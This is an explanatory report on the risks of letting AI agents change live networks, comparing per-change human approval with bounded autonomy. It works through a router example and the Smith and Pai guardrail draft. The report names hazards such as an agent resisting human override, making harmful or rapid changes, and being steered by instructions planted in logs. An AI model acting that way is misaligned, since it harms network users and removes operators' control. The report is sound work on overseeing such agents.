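# Risks of moving from AI advice to autonomous AI action in network operations

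## How networks are operated and what human approval does

Network operations is the work of keeping a computer or telecom network running, which includes monitoring it, finding faults, changing device configurations and restoring service when something breaks. Engineers have used software for this for decades, mostly scripts and rules they wrote themselves. More recently they have added AI systems built on large language models, which can read alarms, logs and manuals together and suggest a probable cause and a fix. An agent is software that uses such a model to choose its own steps and tools, and some agents can also change the network.

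In advisory mode, the AI proposes a diagnosis or a change, and a person approves or carries out every change. In a closed loop, software observes the network, decides, acts and checks the result without a person approving each action. In bounded autonomy, the software runs a closed loop, but people set limits beforehand on which actions it may take, what it may act on, and how often.

AI agents in network teams mainly advise, though autonomous systems are gaining ground, according to LeMagIT's *AIOps pour le réseau* (2026). Vendors still release new tools that advise engineers, such as Kilter AI (Dubie, 2026, *BackBox brings AI to network automation but keeps humans in control*). In telecoms, agents now analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, but operators' longer-term ambition is for agents to make and execute decisions without people (Pearce, 2026, *Autonomous networks are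 one thing*). TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers, has promoted that ambition since 2019. It has also urged operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions (Daws, 2026, *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*).

### Routers, routes and configuration changes

A router receives packets of data on one link and sends each out on another, towards its destination. It chooses the link by looking up the destination address in a table. The router's control plane fills this table by exchanging routing information with other routers and computing paths. The management plane is the set of interfaces through which people and software log in to the router and change it.

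The control plane relies mainly on two protocols. OSPF (Open Shortest Path First) runs inside one organisation's network. Each router sends a description of its own links to all the others, so every router has the same map of the network. Engineers assign each link a number, called its cost, and routers compute the path with the lowest total cost. BGP (Border Gateway Protocol) connects one organisation's network to another's. Two routers maintain a long-lived connection, called a session, over which each announces the blocks of addresses it can reach and the networks along the way. A BGP router has no full map. It ranks the announcements it receives, putting preferences that engineers have configured, often for reasons of price or contract, ahead of path length. If the session fails, the router normally discards every route it learned over that session.

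After a failure or a change, routers temporarily hold inconsistent information. They exchange updates until their new paths are consistent, a process called convergence that can take from under a second to several minutes. Until then, some packets may circle between routers or be lost.

An engineer can change a router's configuration by logging in remotely and typing commands at its command-line interface. Many devices apply each command as soon as the engineer enters it. Others collect the commands in a draft and apply them together when the engineer enters a final "commit". Software more often uses NETCONF, a protocol for sending configuration as structured messages. Where the device supports it, a program can lock the configuration, edit a draft copy, ask the device to validate the draft and then commit it. *Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues,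 2026), a working draft on AI-driven operations, lists NETCONF and its web-based relative RESTCONF as ways for an agent to send its decisions to devices or their controllers.

A network device's own validation catches malformed or inconsistent settings, but a router will still apply a harmful, well-formed change from any account with the right permissions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in network and IT operations, points out that updates applied in the wrong order can also put the network in unsafe intermediate states, even if the final configuration is correct.

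The example used from here on is a company's router, R1, which has BGP sessions with two internet providers, A and B. The company's engineers have configured R1 to prefer A, which is cheaper, and to keep B as a fallback. One afternoon the session with A drops for a minute. R1 discards the routes that came from A and sends outgoing traffic through B. Incoming traffic also moves to B as the route change propagates through other networks. When the session returns, A announces its routes again and R1 moves traffic back, so traffic has shifted twice without anyone changing the configuration.

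The monitoring system now shows a "session down" alarm, a burst of route changes, a jump in traffic on the link to B and a "session up" message. The cause could be a damaged cable, a restart at A, an overloaded processor in R1 or a mistaken change someone made an hour earlier. The first alarm looks much the same in each case.

### The operating cycle

Bilal and colleagues divide the work of changing a network into five stages: capturing what the operator wants, turning it into device changes, validating them, deploying them in phases, and monitoring afterwards, with rollback (restoring the state recorded before the change) where necessary. Fault repair adds detection and diagnosis before these stages, creating a cycle of detecting, analysing, validating, executing and verifying that ends when the fault is resolved or escalated.

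At R1, detection is the alarm. Analysis means looking for the cause by checking R1's logs, recent changes and the physical link, and perhaps calling provider A. Suppose the cause appears to be an unstable link to A. The obvious remediation action (a change made to fix a detected problem) is to lower R1's preference for A so that traffic stays on B until somebody repairs the link.

Validation means working out what that change would do before anybody makes it, including whether the link to B can carry all of the traffic and whether some other policy depends on A being the preferred path. Engineers can answer part of this with tools such as Batfish, which builds a model of the network from its configuration files and computes the routes an edit would produce. They answer the rest by reading and thinking. Wu and colleagues describe operators who review the design of the solution and evaluate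 all the impacts of a change before making it, and who are growing more cautious about making changes at all.

Execution sends the new preference to R1. Verification then tests whether the change worked and whether it broke anything else; Wu and colleagues mention test calls, traffic monitoring and checking table entries by hand. If both tests pass, the engineer closes the incident. Otherwise, the engineer rolls back the change or passes the problem to a specialist or to provider A. In the procedure Bilal and colleagues propose for agents, the agent must similarly stop and escalate when a policy check fails or it uses up its allotted time or tool calls, and it may not make any change that a required check has rejected.

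| Step | Advisory mode | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitoring software raises an alarm | The same |
| Analyse | AI suggests a cause; an engineer accepts or corrects it | Agent settles on a cause |
| Validate | Engineer judges the proposed change, often with checking software | Software allows or blocks the change |
| Execute | Engineer makes the change or releases it | Agent sends the change |
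| Verify | Engineer runs tests and watches traffic | Agent runs tests and reads the results |
| Resolve or escalate | Engineer closes the incident or passes it on | Agent closes it, rolls back or calls a person |

Advisory and autonomous modes differ mainly between analysis and execution, where advisory mode requires a person to approve each proposed change. Detection hardly differs, and execution differs less than one might expect, since scripts have pushed configurations to routers for many years.

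### The autonomy ladder

Talk of "more" or "less" autonomy is vague about what exactly the software may do. Bilal and colleagues define each rung of their autonomy ladder by permissions instead. For rung *k* they write

$$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}},\; T_k^{\text{write}},\; G_k)$$

where the first term is the set of tools that only read the network's state, the second is the set of tools that can write, and *G* is the set of gates that a write has to pass and cannot bypass. Gates include policy checks, tests that some required property of the network still holds, human approvals, and rules for trying a change on a small part of the network first.

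| Rung | Read tools | Write tools | Gates and other controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search, retrieval, summaries, suggested queries | None | Links to sources, removal of sensitive data, rate limits |
| Analyst | The same, plus telemetry queries and models of what depends on what | None without supervision | Findings must cite tool output; rules for stopping and escalating |
| Planner–executor | The same | Drafts changes; executes only through approved safe tools | Checks on policy and required properties, minimal permissions, rollback plan |
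| Closed-loop controller | Continuous monitoring | Executes continuously within a narrow range of actions | Strict action limits, automatic rollback, continuous monitors, periodic audits |

Elsewhere in the survey, Bilal and colleagues divide write tools into those that propose changes and those that execute them. An agent may draft a new preference for R1 without having a tool to apply it. They say an agent moves from advice to autonomy once it has at least one tool that executes changes, and from then on they treat verification, rollback and audit as obligations.

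That boundary does not quite coincide with the loss of human approval. A planner–executor still works in advisory mode if its gates include a person's approval of every change. Without that approval, the same software with the same tools runs a closed loop. In the formula, this removes one member of *G*, and the remaining gates have to do whatever it did.

The ladder names levels of autonomy. According to the paper that defines it, the paper's equations do not show that any deployment is safe. The paper lists 13 operational systems from literature up to August 2026: one copilot, seven analysts and five planner–executors. None demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent assurance.

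### The TM Forum levels

Telecom operators mostly use a different six-level scale that TM Forum first set out in 2019. It scores five activities: execution, awareness of the network's state, analysis, decision, and intent (setting the goal). The version in TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) assigns each activity to people, the system, or both.

| Level | What the system does | People hold | People share with the system |
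|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Assists with monitoring only | All five activities | – |
| 1, assisted | Executes specific repetitive subtasks that people have configured | Analysis, decision, intent | Execution, awareness |
| 2, partial | Runs closed loops for specific units under fixed rules | Decision, intent | Awareness, analysis |
| 3, conditional | Senses changes in real time and adjusts itself in certain domains, under programmable policies | Intent | Analysis, decision |
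| 4, high | Decides across domains, using prediction, AI models and continuous learning | – | Intent |
| 5, full | Runs closed loops across all services and domains, for their whole life | – | – |

The original table, in TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks* (2019), left awareness at Level 1 and analysis at Level 2 entirely to people. The 2024 version otherwise divides the work in the same way. 3GPP, the standards body for mobile networks, divides the tasks as the 2024 version does, at least up to Level 4, in a specification reproduced in itecspec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*.

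The system takes over all execution at Level 2 but does not take over decision-making fully until Level 4. At Level 2, the system runs closed loops, but people still make the decisions, because an engineer writes the fixed rules in advance and the system applies them when their conditions occur. At Level 4, according to TM Forum, AI generates the rules. The 3GPP text on fault management, in itecspec's *Generic autonomous network level*, describes the same step. At Level 3, the system can choose a recovery action for certain faults, but it uses control information that people supply. At Level 4, it also produces that control information for certain scenarios.

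A person can approve each change as it comes up or approve a class of changes in advance. Bounded autonomy keeps only the advance approval. An agent that also writes its own rules is subject to less human approval of either kind.

Level 4 still includes some human review. TM Forum's target for fault management at that level is automatic repair of faults that software can fix remotely, with manual review for certain faults, and automatic processing of at least 90% of sub-scenarios. *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (Telecoms Tech News, 2026) stresses that operators earn the level for one job in one part of the network. Its example is NBN Co in Australia, which earned a validation in June 2026 for handling a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades fixed wireless service. The validated system predicts the degradation, isolates the cause, generates a fix and carries it out,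 with automatic rollback and no human intervention "in the standard operational flow". That qualifier matters because an engineer's judgement is worth most in unusual cases. The same article cites research on 50 operators, none of which had removed the human reviewer from exception handling.

By June 2026 TM Forum had awarded 40 such validations to 17 operators. Each covers one narrow job, so they are consistent with the survey, which found no broad, independently assured closed loops. Figures for companies' overall levels are less reliable. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports a TM Forum survey in which 21% of respondents put their companies at Level 3 or above overall, and an Accenture study that puts 79% of telecom companies at Level 0 or 1. TM Forum itself has found its assessment tool too subjective and too high-level. A company's level is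 therefore a poor guide to which of its changes a person approves.

### What the approval step supplies

Both scales can record that a person approves a change, but neither breaks down what the approval does for the network. This report's own analysis, which is not a finding from the works above, separates four functions: judgement of the change, delay, a natural limit on the pace of changes, and a responsible person who can stop the process.

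The most obvious function of human approval is judgement. An engineer sees the proposal to lower R1's preference for A, remembers an email about maintenance at A that afternoon, and rejects the proposal. The agent may never have had access to that email. Bilal and colleagues want the reviewer to receive a structured bundle containing the exact change, its preconditions, the checks already completed, the plan for a staged rollout, the triggers for rollback and pointers to the evidence. Nearly all of this helps the reviewer judge the change. They add that such a bundle does not automatically make approvals good. An engineer who clicks "approve" without reading it supplies little judgement, though the approval still serves some of the other three functions.

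Human approval adds delay because proposals wait in a queue. The proposal about R1 might wait ten minutes before anybody opens it. By then the session with A is back, the routers have probably settled on their paths, and there is nothing left to fix. Operators usually consider this delay a drawback, and they are right, because if A had stayed down and the link to B had filled up, customers would have suffered for those ten minutes. But the delay also filters out faults that clear by themselves and prevents many changes from being made while the network is still converging.

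Human approval limits the pace of changes because an engineer can review only so many in an hour. If the session with A drops and returns 20 times in an hour, an agent that responds to every drop and every return would change R1 40 times. An engineer would make one or two changes and then telephone the provider. This limit disappears quickly once software makes the decisions. Fierce Network reports that T-Mobile's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected during a winter storm in January 2026. At two minutes each, approving them would have taken an engineer 1,000 hours. That is a good argument for automating antenna adjustments in a storm, and it also gives a sense of how low the human limit was.

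The person who approved the change to R1 knows it is happening, has a reason to watch what follows, can refuse the next step and will have to answer for the change afterwards. In a closed loop, an operator has to arrange all of this deliberately by deciding who receives the alert, who has the access to halt the agent and what record the agent leaves. For Pearce, a defining question for telecom operators is how far they can safely trust an agent with decisions when they have no proof of what it did, why it did it or whether it stayed within the limits they set.

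Of the four things human approval provides, usually only judgement is intended. When a team asks an engineer to approve an urgent repair, it is generally asking whether the repair is right. The delay and the limit on pace are side effects of using a person, and often so is the attention that person pays. However, many organisations deliberately delay planned work by restricting it to set hours, and some require a named owner for every change.

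Removing approval takes away its other functions as well as the engineer's judgement, however good the agent is, unless the operator puts something in their place, such as a waiting period, a rate limit or an alert to a named engineer. The usual argument for removing approval is that the agent's judgement has become as good as the engineer's. That may be true for a given class of faults, but it justifies replacing only the judgement. For example, an agent could correctly diagnose the unstable link to A and choose the same fix as the engineer, but still apply it five seconds after the session drops, undo it a minute later, and be on its tenth round before anybody looks at R1.

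## The case for human approval of every consequential change

Some operators and suppliers want to let AI agents keep proposing changes to live networks but require an engineer to approve any change that could do serious harm. Most expect to relax this rule as the technology improves. They argue that a wrong change can spread far beyond the device where it starts, that engineers know things the monitoring data does not contain, and that a harmful repair usually does more damage than a late one.

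### What operators and suppliers have said

Reza Rahnama, who runs BT's mobile networks, expects agents to become a powerful tool and eventually produce self-optimising networks. But he thinks it is too early for a fully closed loop because of the risk of network faults, according to TahawulTech's *What role will AI Agents play in network operations?*, an undated report of a panel discussion. On the same panel, Rudolf Strijkers, a lead architect at the Swiss operator Swisscom, expected an agent with unrestricted access to the network to act like a child "being a little naughty". Swisscom therefore used agents only "in very restricted cases". Susan White of Netcracker, which sells software to operators, warned that even a successful repair could "create ten more faults somewhere else".

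BT and Swisscom both have larger ambitions. ZenML's *Journey Towards Autonomous Network Operations with AI/ML and Dark NOC*, also undated, describes Rahnama's long-term vision of a largely self-running network, in which machines would make the immediate decisions that keep it going and people would work out afterwards why something failed. In Telco in 20's podcast interview *Swisscom is building the AI-first telco* (21 July 2026), Swisscom's technology chief, Mark Düsener, said agents would take over work that engineers now do at the command line, and that somebody would have to make sure the agents "behave". He did not say whether a person would approve each command.

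A supplier, Rakuten Symphony, draws the most precise line between what an agent may do alone and what a person should approve. Its *AI Agents of Chaos*, published on 30 July 2026, summarised a discussion between the company and Boost Mobile, a US operator. According to that summary, operators may trust an agent to take a node out of the network on its own if the node is raising alarms, the criteria for acting are clearly met, and removal is the prescribed remedy. If the remedy involves router settings, routing logic or the subscriber database, which holds customers' service records, the agent should only recommend it and a person should authorise it. Rakuten Symphony's earlier *How AI earns trust in autonomous operations* (2025) described engineers who began by automating low-risk tasks such as network audits and gave the software more freedom as it proved reliable. The 2026 statement does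 not yet extend that freedom to changing a live network's configuration.

Rakuten Symphony's distinction gives "consequential" a usable meaning. Taking out one of several identical nodes removes a known amount of capacity, and an engineer can put the node back, but a routing change can redirect traffic on devices the agent never touched. By this test, the proposal to lower R1's preference for provider A needs an engineer's approval, even though it edits only one line on one router.

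*Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* (Tsipursky, 2026) also argues that operators need to cap what an agent can do before a person signs off. In TelecomTV's *Enabling the autonomous network with AI*, Ahmed Hafez of Deutsche Telekom did not think generative AI was yet precise enough to give his company confidence in closed loops. These are the opinions of experienced people, some of whom have products to sell, and they offered no error rates. Still, practice seems consistent with this caution. *Deploying agentic AI in live networks* (Pearce, 2026) introduces a September panel that discussed why an industry index had found so few genuinely agentic systems in production.

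### How one wrong change spreads

In TelecomTV's *The Path to Autonomous Networks*, a conference debate about automation in general, Prashant Agarwal of Intel gave the example of software that removes a seemingly unused route and thereby breaks a failover mechanism somewhere else. At R1, the route through provider B normally carries almost no traffic. If an agent removed it, every test that afternoon would pass. The company would discover the problem only when provider A next failed and the whole office lost its internet connection.

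A change can also spread through the routing protocols. R1 should announce only the company's own addresses to B. If an agent deletes the filter that enforces this while repairing the session with B, R1 may announce to B all the routes it has learned from A. Unless B has its own filter, it may start sending traffic for other organisations through R1, because providers usually prefer routes learned from a paying customer. R1 is a small office router and would drop most of that traffic.

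*Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) describes a larger case inside Google. Engineers were moving a group of links between two cities from one border router to another. The link configuration and the routing information briefly disagreed, which triggered a bug in the software that models the network. That software then listed some blocks of addresses as belonging to more than one data-centre cluster. The developers of a second program, which manages bandwidth, had assumed this could never happen. The program treated the whole backbone as failed and moved all of its traffic to and from several cities onto Google's other backbone, which overloaded and dropped packets. Nothing in the plan for moving the links would have led a reviewer to check the bandwidth software.

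### Google's record of network failures

The same study is the best-known evidence that changes are dangerous. After each large network failure of a new kind, Google's teams write a report with a timeline, the impact and the root causes, which engineers confirm by reproducing at least part of the failure. Govindan and colleagues analysed all 103 such reports from a two-year period. They classified each failure by cause, duration and severity, and recorded whether it happened during a management operation, which is work on the network such as installing new control software, upgrading a router or replacing a part.

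Nearly 70 of the 103 failures happened while a management operation was in progress on the part of the network that failed. More than 30 of the failures left some traffic with no path, often for an entire cluster, and about 80% lasted between 10 and 100 minutes.

The two-thirds figure does not mean that changes caused two-thirds of the failures. Google's engineers are always working on some part of the network, so some failures will coincide with an operation by chance. Govindan and colleagues say the operation was not always the root cause. They also warn against using their data to estimate how often an operation leads to a failure, because the reports leave out repeats of known failures. A later Google paper makes a stronger causal claim, but only about Google's data-centre networks. *CAPA*, an undated draft by Liu, Scott and colleagues, attributes at least 58% of outages in those networks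 since 2018 to management operations.

These figures support caution about any network change, including one made by an AI agent. But the 2016 study predates agents built on language models and covers operations carried out by engineers and conventional automation, so it cannot show whether an agent's changes would be more or less dangerous than an engineer's.

The study is also hard to use as evidence for human approval. Google already documented the steps, estimated duration and assessed risk of its operations in advance. If the risk was high, operators moved services elsewhere before starting. The failures happened anyway, and mistaken risk assessment is one of the study's 19 root-cause categories.

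### What the engineer knows

The engineer's email about maintenance at A is one example of what monitoring data leaves out. She might also know that B charges extra above a certain volume of traffic, so keeping all traffic on B for a week would be expensive. She might have just heard from A's support desk that a technician was about to restart a line card. She might know that the finance team is running its year-end transfer tonight and that nobody should touch R1 until it ends. Each of these facts would change the right decision, and R1's logs contain none of them.

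Düsener's account suggests that a lot of this knowledge is still in people's heads. He said he knows by name whom he would call if Swisscom's network went down, and he now tells those experts to write their knowledge down in a form everybody can use. Chris Lewis, an analyst who argued the sceptical side in the TelecomTV debate, said the industry struggles to build such knowledge into its automation. Düsener also pointed out that an agent can make mistakes without hallucinating. If the company's records are inconsistent, both agents and people will base their decisions on wrong data.

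This part of the argument is strong today, but it will weaken as operators connect agents to maintenance calendars, contracts and support tickets. Agents will still lack facts that nobody has recorded yet, such as the phone call to A. In those cases, approval helps only if the approver took the call or has spoken to the person who did. A night-shift engineer who has never worked on R1 may have less information about it than the agent has.

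### When waiting costs more

One argument for human approval is that a wrong repair can do more harm than a late one. Engineers build networks with spare paths, and because R1 falls back to B by itself, a late repair may do no harm. A wrong repair can take away the spare path as well. It can also cut engineers off from the equipment they need to reach to undo it, a danger that Liu and colleagues call a real concern for networking. On this view, a careful operator should accept many late repairs to avoid one harmful change.

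A simple inequality shows when that is right. Approval is worth its delay when

$$q\,c\,H > (1-q)\,D\,t$$

Here *q* is the chance that the agent's proposed change is wrong, *c* is the share of wrong changes the approver would catch, and *H* is the harm a wrong change would do. *D* is the harm the fault does per minute, and *t* is how many minutes the proposal waits. The left side is the harm that approval prevents on average, and the right side is the harm from delaying good repairs.

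The numbers in this example for R1 are invented. The company has 1,000 staff, and a wrong change would cut all of them off for an hour, so *H* is 60,000 staff-minutes. One proposal in 20 is wrong and the engineer catches half of the wrong ones, so approval prevents an average of 1,500 staff-minutes of harm per proposal. While B can carry all the traffic, *D* is close to zero and waiting for approval does almost no harm. If the link to B fills up and half the staff cannot work, *D* becomes 500, and a ten-minute wait loses an average of 4,750 staff-minutes, about three times the harm that approval prevents. Approval is then worth having only if the engineer answers within about three minutes.

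The premise that a late repair is better than a harmful one holds when the network's spare capacity can absorb the fault, but it can fail once that capacity is gone. T-Mobile's antenna adjustments during the winter storm are an example. More than a million customers lost power, and if the adjustments had needed approval, phone users would have stayed without a signal while the proposals waited for review. Google has a similar problem with ordinary failures. Its internal target for user-facing traffic in 2016 was no more than a few minutes of downtime a month, and Liu and colleagues say any failure that requires human intervention will almost certainly cause the affected part of the cloud to miss that target.

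A supporter of approval can fairly answer that adjusting an antenna is not a consequential change in Rakuten Symphony's sense, because each adjustment has a mostly local effect and is easy to reverse. But some changes are both far-reaching and urgent, such as rerouting traffic around a failed backbone link when the spare path is already full. If these changes need approval, the operator has to either keep someone on duty who can judge a proposal within a minute or two, or accept a longer outage.

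### The objection that people also make bad changes

Outshift, a Cisco unit that worked with Swisscom, describes a routine configuration change meant to improve traffic routing on Swisscom's network. Engineers had tested the change in a physical lab, but the tests missed an effect on a dependent service, and the configuration lacked a copy of one routing metric. Once the change was live, routers forwarded packets in a loop and customers lost service.

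One of the Google failures began with a change much like the one proposed for R1. Engineers lowered a link's preference to take traffic off it before testing it for errors. Some live traffic remained on the link, and the tests caused part of it to be lost. The losses set off a chain of failed connections that brought down the cluster's entire control plane. Govindan and colleagues note that Google had several ways of taking traffic off a link and that operators might not understand the differences between them.

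Supporters of automation conclude that keeping people in charge is riskier. Brandon Larson of Mavenir, a network software company, said in the TelecomTV debate that operators want automation partly because people introduce errors and inconsistency. In an older interview with Mobile Europe, BT's Neil McRae said "what keeps us awake is breaking something", but he thought modern networks were so complex that the risk was bigger without automation.

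Supporters of approval reply that it uses both the agent and the engineer. The agent writes the change and the engineer reviews it, so each can catch the other's mistakes. Lewis made this point when he called for at least two pairs of eyes in every cycle. Approvers may catch few mistakes in practice, but that is still better than having no approver if the delay does little harm. Approval also limits repeated mistakes. An engineer who misunderstands a setting will usually get it wrong on one router and then see the result, whereas an agent with the same misunderstanding could repeat the error on every router that raises the same alarm.

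This is a good reply to proposals to remove the engineer and put nothing in her place, but few people propose that. The serious alternative is bounded autonomy, in which software enforces the limits. Google built such a system for its data-centre networks because it did not want their availability to depend on "the good intentions of every engineer and operator". Liu and colleagues report that the total duration of outages related to management operations fell by 82% over five years, after adjusting for the growth of the networks. The system regulated engineers and conventional software, so the result is little evidence of how well the same limits would hold an AI agent. It does suggest that software can prevent many of the accidents that people hope an approver will catch. The approver is hardest to replace when a decision depends on information that no system has recorded, such as the phone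 call to provider A.

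## The case for letting AI act within fixed limits

Supporters of bounded autonomy want people to decide in advance what an agent may do, then let it act without asking each time. They accept that a wrong change can spread and that engineers know things the agent does not. They therefore want software to enforce rules against dangerous changes, so that engineers don't have to get up at night to approve harmless ones.

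The big equipment makers broadly take this position. Nokia's Oguz Sunay says in Fierce Network's undated article *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks* that "the operator's policy must govern the outcome." He wants people to use their judgement in setting and approving policy rather than in every routine decision. Akhil Gokul of Ericsson and Arjun Nanjundappa of Samsung also want the operator to control what agents may do. Nanjundappa's example is an agent that may modify only one slice of a mobile network, or restart only one network program, so that a bad repair does not spread. Nokia and Ericsson were less definite about who pays if a permitted action causes an outage, telling Fierce Network that this would depend on the contract, the authority given to the agent, the law and the facts of the incident.

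Fixed limits could make approval unnecessary because they reduce *H*, the harm a wrong change can do, in the inequality used earlier to weigh approval against delay, $qcH > (1-q)Dt$. If the agent on R1 may restart a BGP session but may not edit the configuration, the worst likely result is that all 1,000 staff lose their connection for two minutes. *H* then falls from 60,000 staff-minutes to 2,000. With the same invented error rates as before, approval now prevents an average of 50 staff-minutes of harm per proposal. If a fault is keeping half the staff from working, approval is worth having only if the engineer answers within about six seconds.

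This reasoning works if the limits really do keep *H* low, and if the actions they leave are worth automating.

### The Smith and Pai draft

*Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026) proposes a full set of limits for agents that change routers and switches. Smith and Pai both work for Arrcus, a network software company. They submitted the paper on 25 March 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working paper of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the standards for protocols such as BGP and NETCONF. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft. Theirs is an individual draft, so no IETF group has adopted it and the IETF has not endorsed it. They intended it to inform the industry, not to become a standard. It expired in September 2026, and they do not appear to have published a later version.

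Smith and Pai credit their ideas to experience with such systems on production networks, but they give no operating data, such as how many devices the agents managed, how often the rules blocked a proposal or whether a harmful change ever got through. The draft is useful as a detailed proposal, but not as evidence that the proposal works.

They name seven hazards of letting AI act autonomously rather than only advise. The agent could make the network worse, cut off management access, make changes during convergence, overwhelm a device with rapid changes, act on hallucinated or incorrect output, leave an inadequate record, or resist a person who tries to override it. Their rules cover only AI systems that can change a device without approval of each action, not purely advisory tools or conventional scripts.

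Like supporters of human approval, Smith and Pai think a missed repair generally does less harm than a wrong one, so an agent that is unsure must do nothing and call a person. They differ in believing that software can recognise enough of the safe cases to let the agent handle those alone.

### A model that proposes and a program that decides

In this design the language model proposes changes to the router but does not make them itself. Conventional software on the device collects measurements, compares them with a learned baseline and raises an alarm when they look abnormal. A second component turns the alarm into a structured query containing the device's state, some history and a summary of the rules. The model, which runs elsewhere, returns a structured proposal. A separate guardrail layer accepts or rejects it, and only an accepted proposal reaches the component that changes the device.

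Smith and Pai accurately call the model "strictly advisory", even though their document is about autonomous agents. The model still gives advice, but a program has replaced the engineer who used to decide whether to take it.

The agent gives the model the rules so that fewer proposals fail, but the guardrail layer still checks every proposal. If the model's reply is malformed or lacks a required field, the agent treats it as a request for human help. If a proposal breaks a rule, the agent rejects it and may request an alternative from the model and include the reason for the rejection.

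*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this kind of gate. It starts from a finite set of action types, $\mathcal{A}$, and a function that decides on each proposal:

$$\sigma(a, p, x) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}$$

Here *a* is the type of action, *p* its parameters and *x* the context, such as the agent's identity and permissions. Suppose the function always gives the same answer for the same inputs, contains no language model, and checks every action before it runs. Then the model's output cannot cause an action that is outside $\mathcal{A}$ or that the function denies. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, but it is still useful. An attacker who plants instructions in a log message might change what the model proposes, but could not add an action to the list $\mathcal{A}$.

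The theorem covers only excluded actions. It does not guarantee that an allowed action is the right one, which matters when the model hallucinates. In Smith and Pai's design, the guardrail layer discards an invented command because it is not on the list. An invented fault is also unlikely to start a repair, because conventional software raises the alarm. An invented cause is harder to stop, because if the model blames the wrong component and proposes a permitted action on it, the proposal looks the same as a correct one.

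### The permission rules

An agent following the draft may take an action only if it is in both the developer's action registry and the operator's allow list. The registry is a fixed catalogue that gives each action's parameters, its risk level and whether the agent can undo it. The operator selects the allow list from the registry for that network. The operator may also keep a block list, which overrides the allow list. The model cannot add to any of these lists. A new type of action requires new code from the developer and approval from the operator.

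An action's risk level determines whether the agent may take it alone or must refer it to an engineer. A low-risk action has no lasting effect, a medium-risk action causes a temporary disruption, and a high-risk action causes a serious disruption or a permanent change. The default ceiling for acting alone is medium risk. Above the ceiling, the agent opens a ticket with its proposal and waits for approval, so the same agent can run a closed loop for some repairs and work in advisory mode for others.

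| Action | Treatment in the draft | What the agent may do by default |
|---|---|---|
| Clear a counter | Low risk | Act alone |
| Ask a BGP neighbour to resend its routes | Low risk | Act alone |
| Restart a BGP session | Medium risk | Act alone |
| Switch an interface on or off | Medium risk | Act alone |
| Change an OSPF cost | High risk | Ask an engineer |
| Change a BGP neighbour's settings | High risk | Ask an engineer |
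| Edit a routing policy or filter | Prohibited | Nothing |

Each action must name exactly one target, so a request to restart "all peers" fails. The guardrail layer also checks parameters against a safe range. The suggested range for an OSPF cost is 1 to 65,534, with the top value, 65,535, reserved for human approval because it has a special meaning in the protocol. This check catches nonsense values but few harmful ones. A cost of 1 could pull traffic from across the network onto a slow link, and a cost of 60,000 could push all traffic off a fast one. Operators that let an agent change costs would be wise to set narrower ranges.

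The device's management interfaces, its loopback interfaces (virtual ports that often serve as a router's permanent address) and anything else the operator lists are off limits to the agent. The agent recognises these interfaces partly by name, looking for "mgmt", "management" or "loopback" anywhere in the name, or "lo" at the start. An interface named "London" would be protected by accident, which does little harm. Failing to protect an interface that needs it is more serious. If engineers log in to a router through an ordinary port called ge-0/0/3, its name matches none of the patterns, so the port is unprotected unless the operator remembers to list it.

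Smith and Pai add ten absolute prohibitions. The agent may never delete a section of the configuration, edit routing policy, change the number that identifies a network in BGP, shut down all interfaces at once, alter management access or login controls, run arbitrary commands, or change its own rules. It may not send configuration details to unapproved outside services or operate without a working audit trail. The operator cannot lift these prohibitions, so a company that wants its agent to edit routing policy has to depart from the draft.

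The agent's freedom also depends on its own health:

| Degradation level | What has failed | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything its permissions cover |
| 1 | Connection to the AI model | Monitor, detect faults and raise alerts |
| 2 | Channels for notifying people | Monitor, detect faults and keep logs |
| 3 | Storage for the audit trail | Keep local logs only |
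| 4 | Collection of measurements | Shut down safely |

The agent may make changes only at level 0. This restriction is sensible, but it could prolong an outage at R1. The model runs outside the router, so if both providers fail and R1 has no separate path to the model, the agent drops to level 1. It then can't restart a session, even though doing so might fix the outage.

When an agent is first installed, remediation is off and dry-run mode is on. An operator must change both settings before the agent can act on the live network.

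### Two proposals for R1

Suppose provider B restarts one of its routers overnight. In the morning, R1's session with B is up, but R1 has received no routes over it. Staff notice nothing because A carries all the traffic, but the company has lost its fallback. The monitoring software detects that the number of routes from B has fallen to zero and raises an alarm at the highest severity. The agent requests the routes from B again, but none arrive. The model then proposes restarting the session with B.

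The second proposal is the earlier one to lower R1's preference for A, which the company's engineers have set in R1's routing policy.

| Check | Restart the session with B | Lower the preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| Both settings permit action, and the agent is at level 0 | Pass | Pass |
| The proposal has the required structure | Pass | Pass |
| The action is in the registry | Pass | Fail |
| The operator allows it and has not blocked it | Pass | Fail |
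| It has one valid target that is not protected | Pass: the session with B | Fail: routing policy is off limits |
| Its risk is at or below the ceiling | Pass: medium | Fail: no registered level |
| It breaks no absolute prohibition | Pass | Fail: it edits routing policy |
| If it cannot be undone, the alarm is at the highest severity | Pass | Not relevant |
| It respects the rules on pace and convergence | Pass | Pass |
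| Decision | Execute | Reject |

The agent records R1's state, restarts the session and checks whether routes have arrived. If they have, it logs the result and closes the incident. Nobody needs to approve the repair, and a failed restart would do little harm because A is carrying the traffic.

The preference change fails at the registry, and the later checks would have stopped it too. Smith and Pai want this redundancy so that a bug in one layer does not let a forbidden action through. An engineer can still make the change by hand, but the rules have returned the agent to an advisory role for the most obvious repair in this example.

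The agent may send the model the reason the proposal failed and request another. One available action with a similar effect is switching off R1's interface to A. This action is in the registry, carries a medium risk and has a single target. It would keep traffic on B, but it is a worse repair because it leaves the company with no fallback if B fails, while lowering A's preference keeps A ready to take over. The agent's check afterwards might also find the session with A down and reverse the change, which would shift the traffic again.

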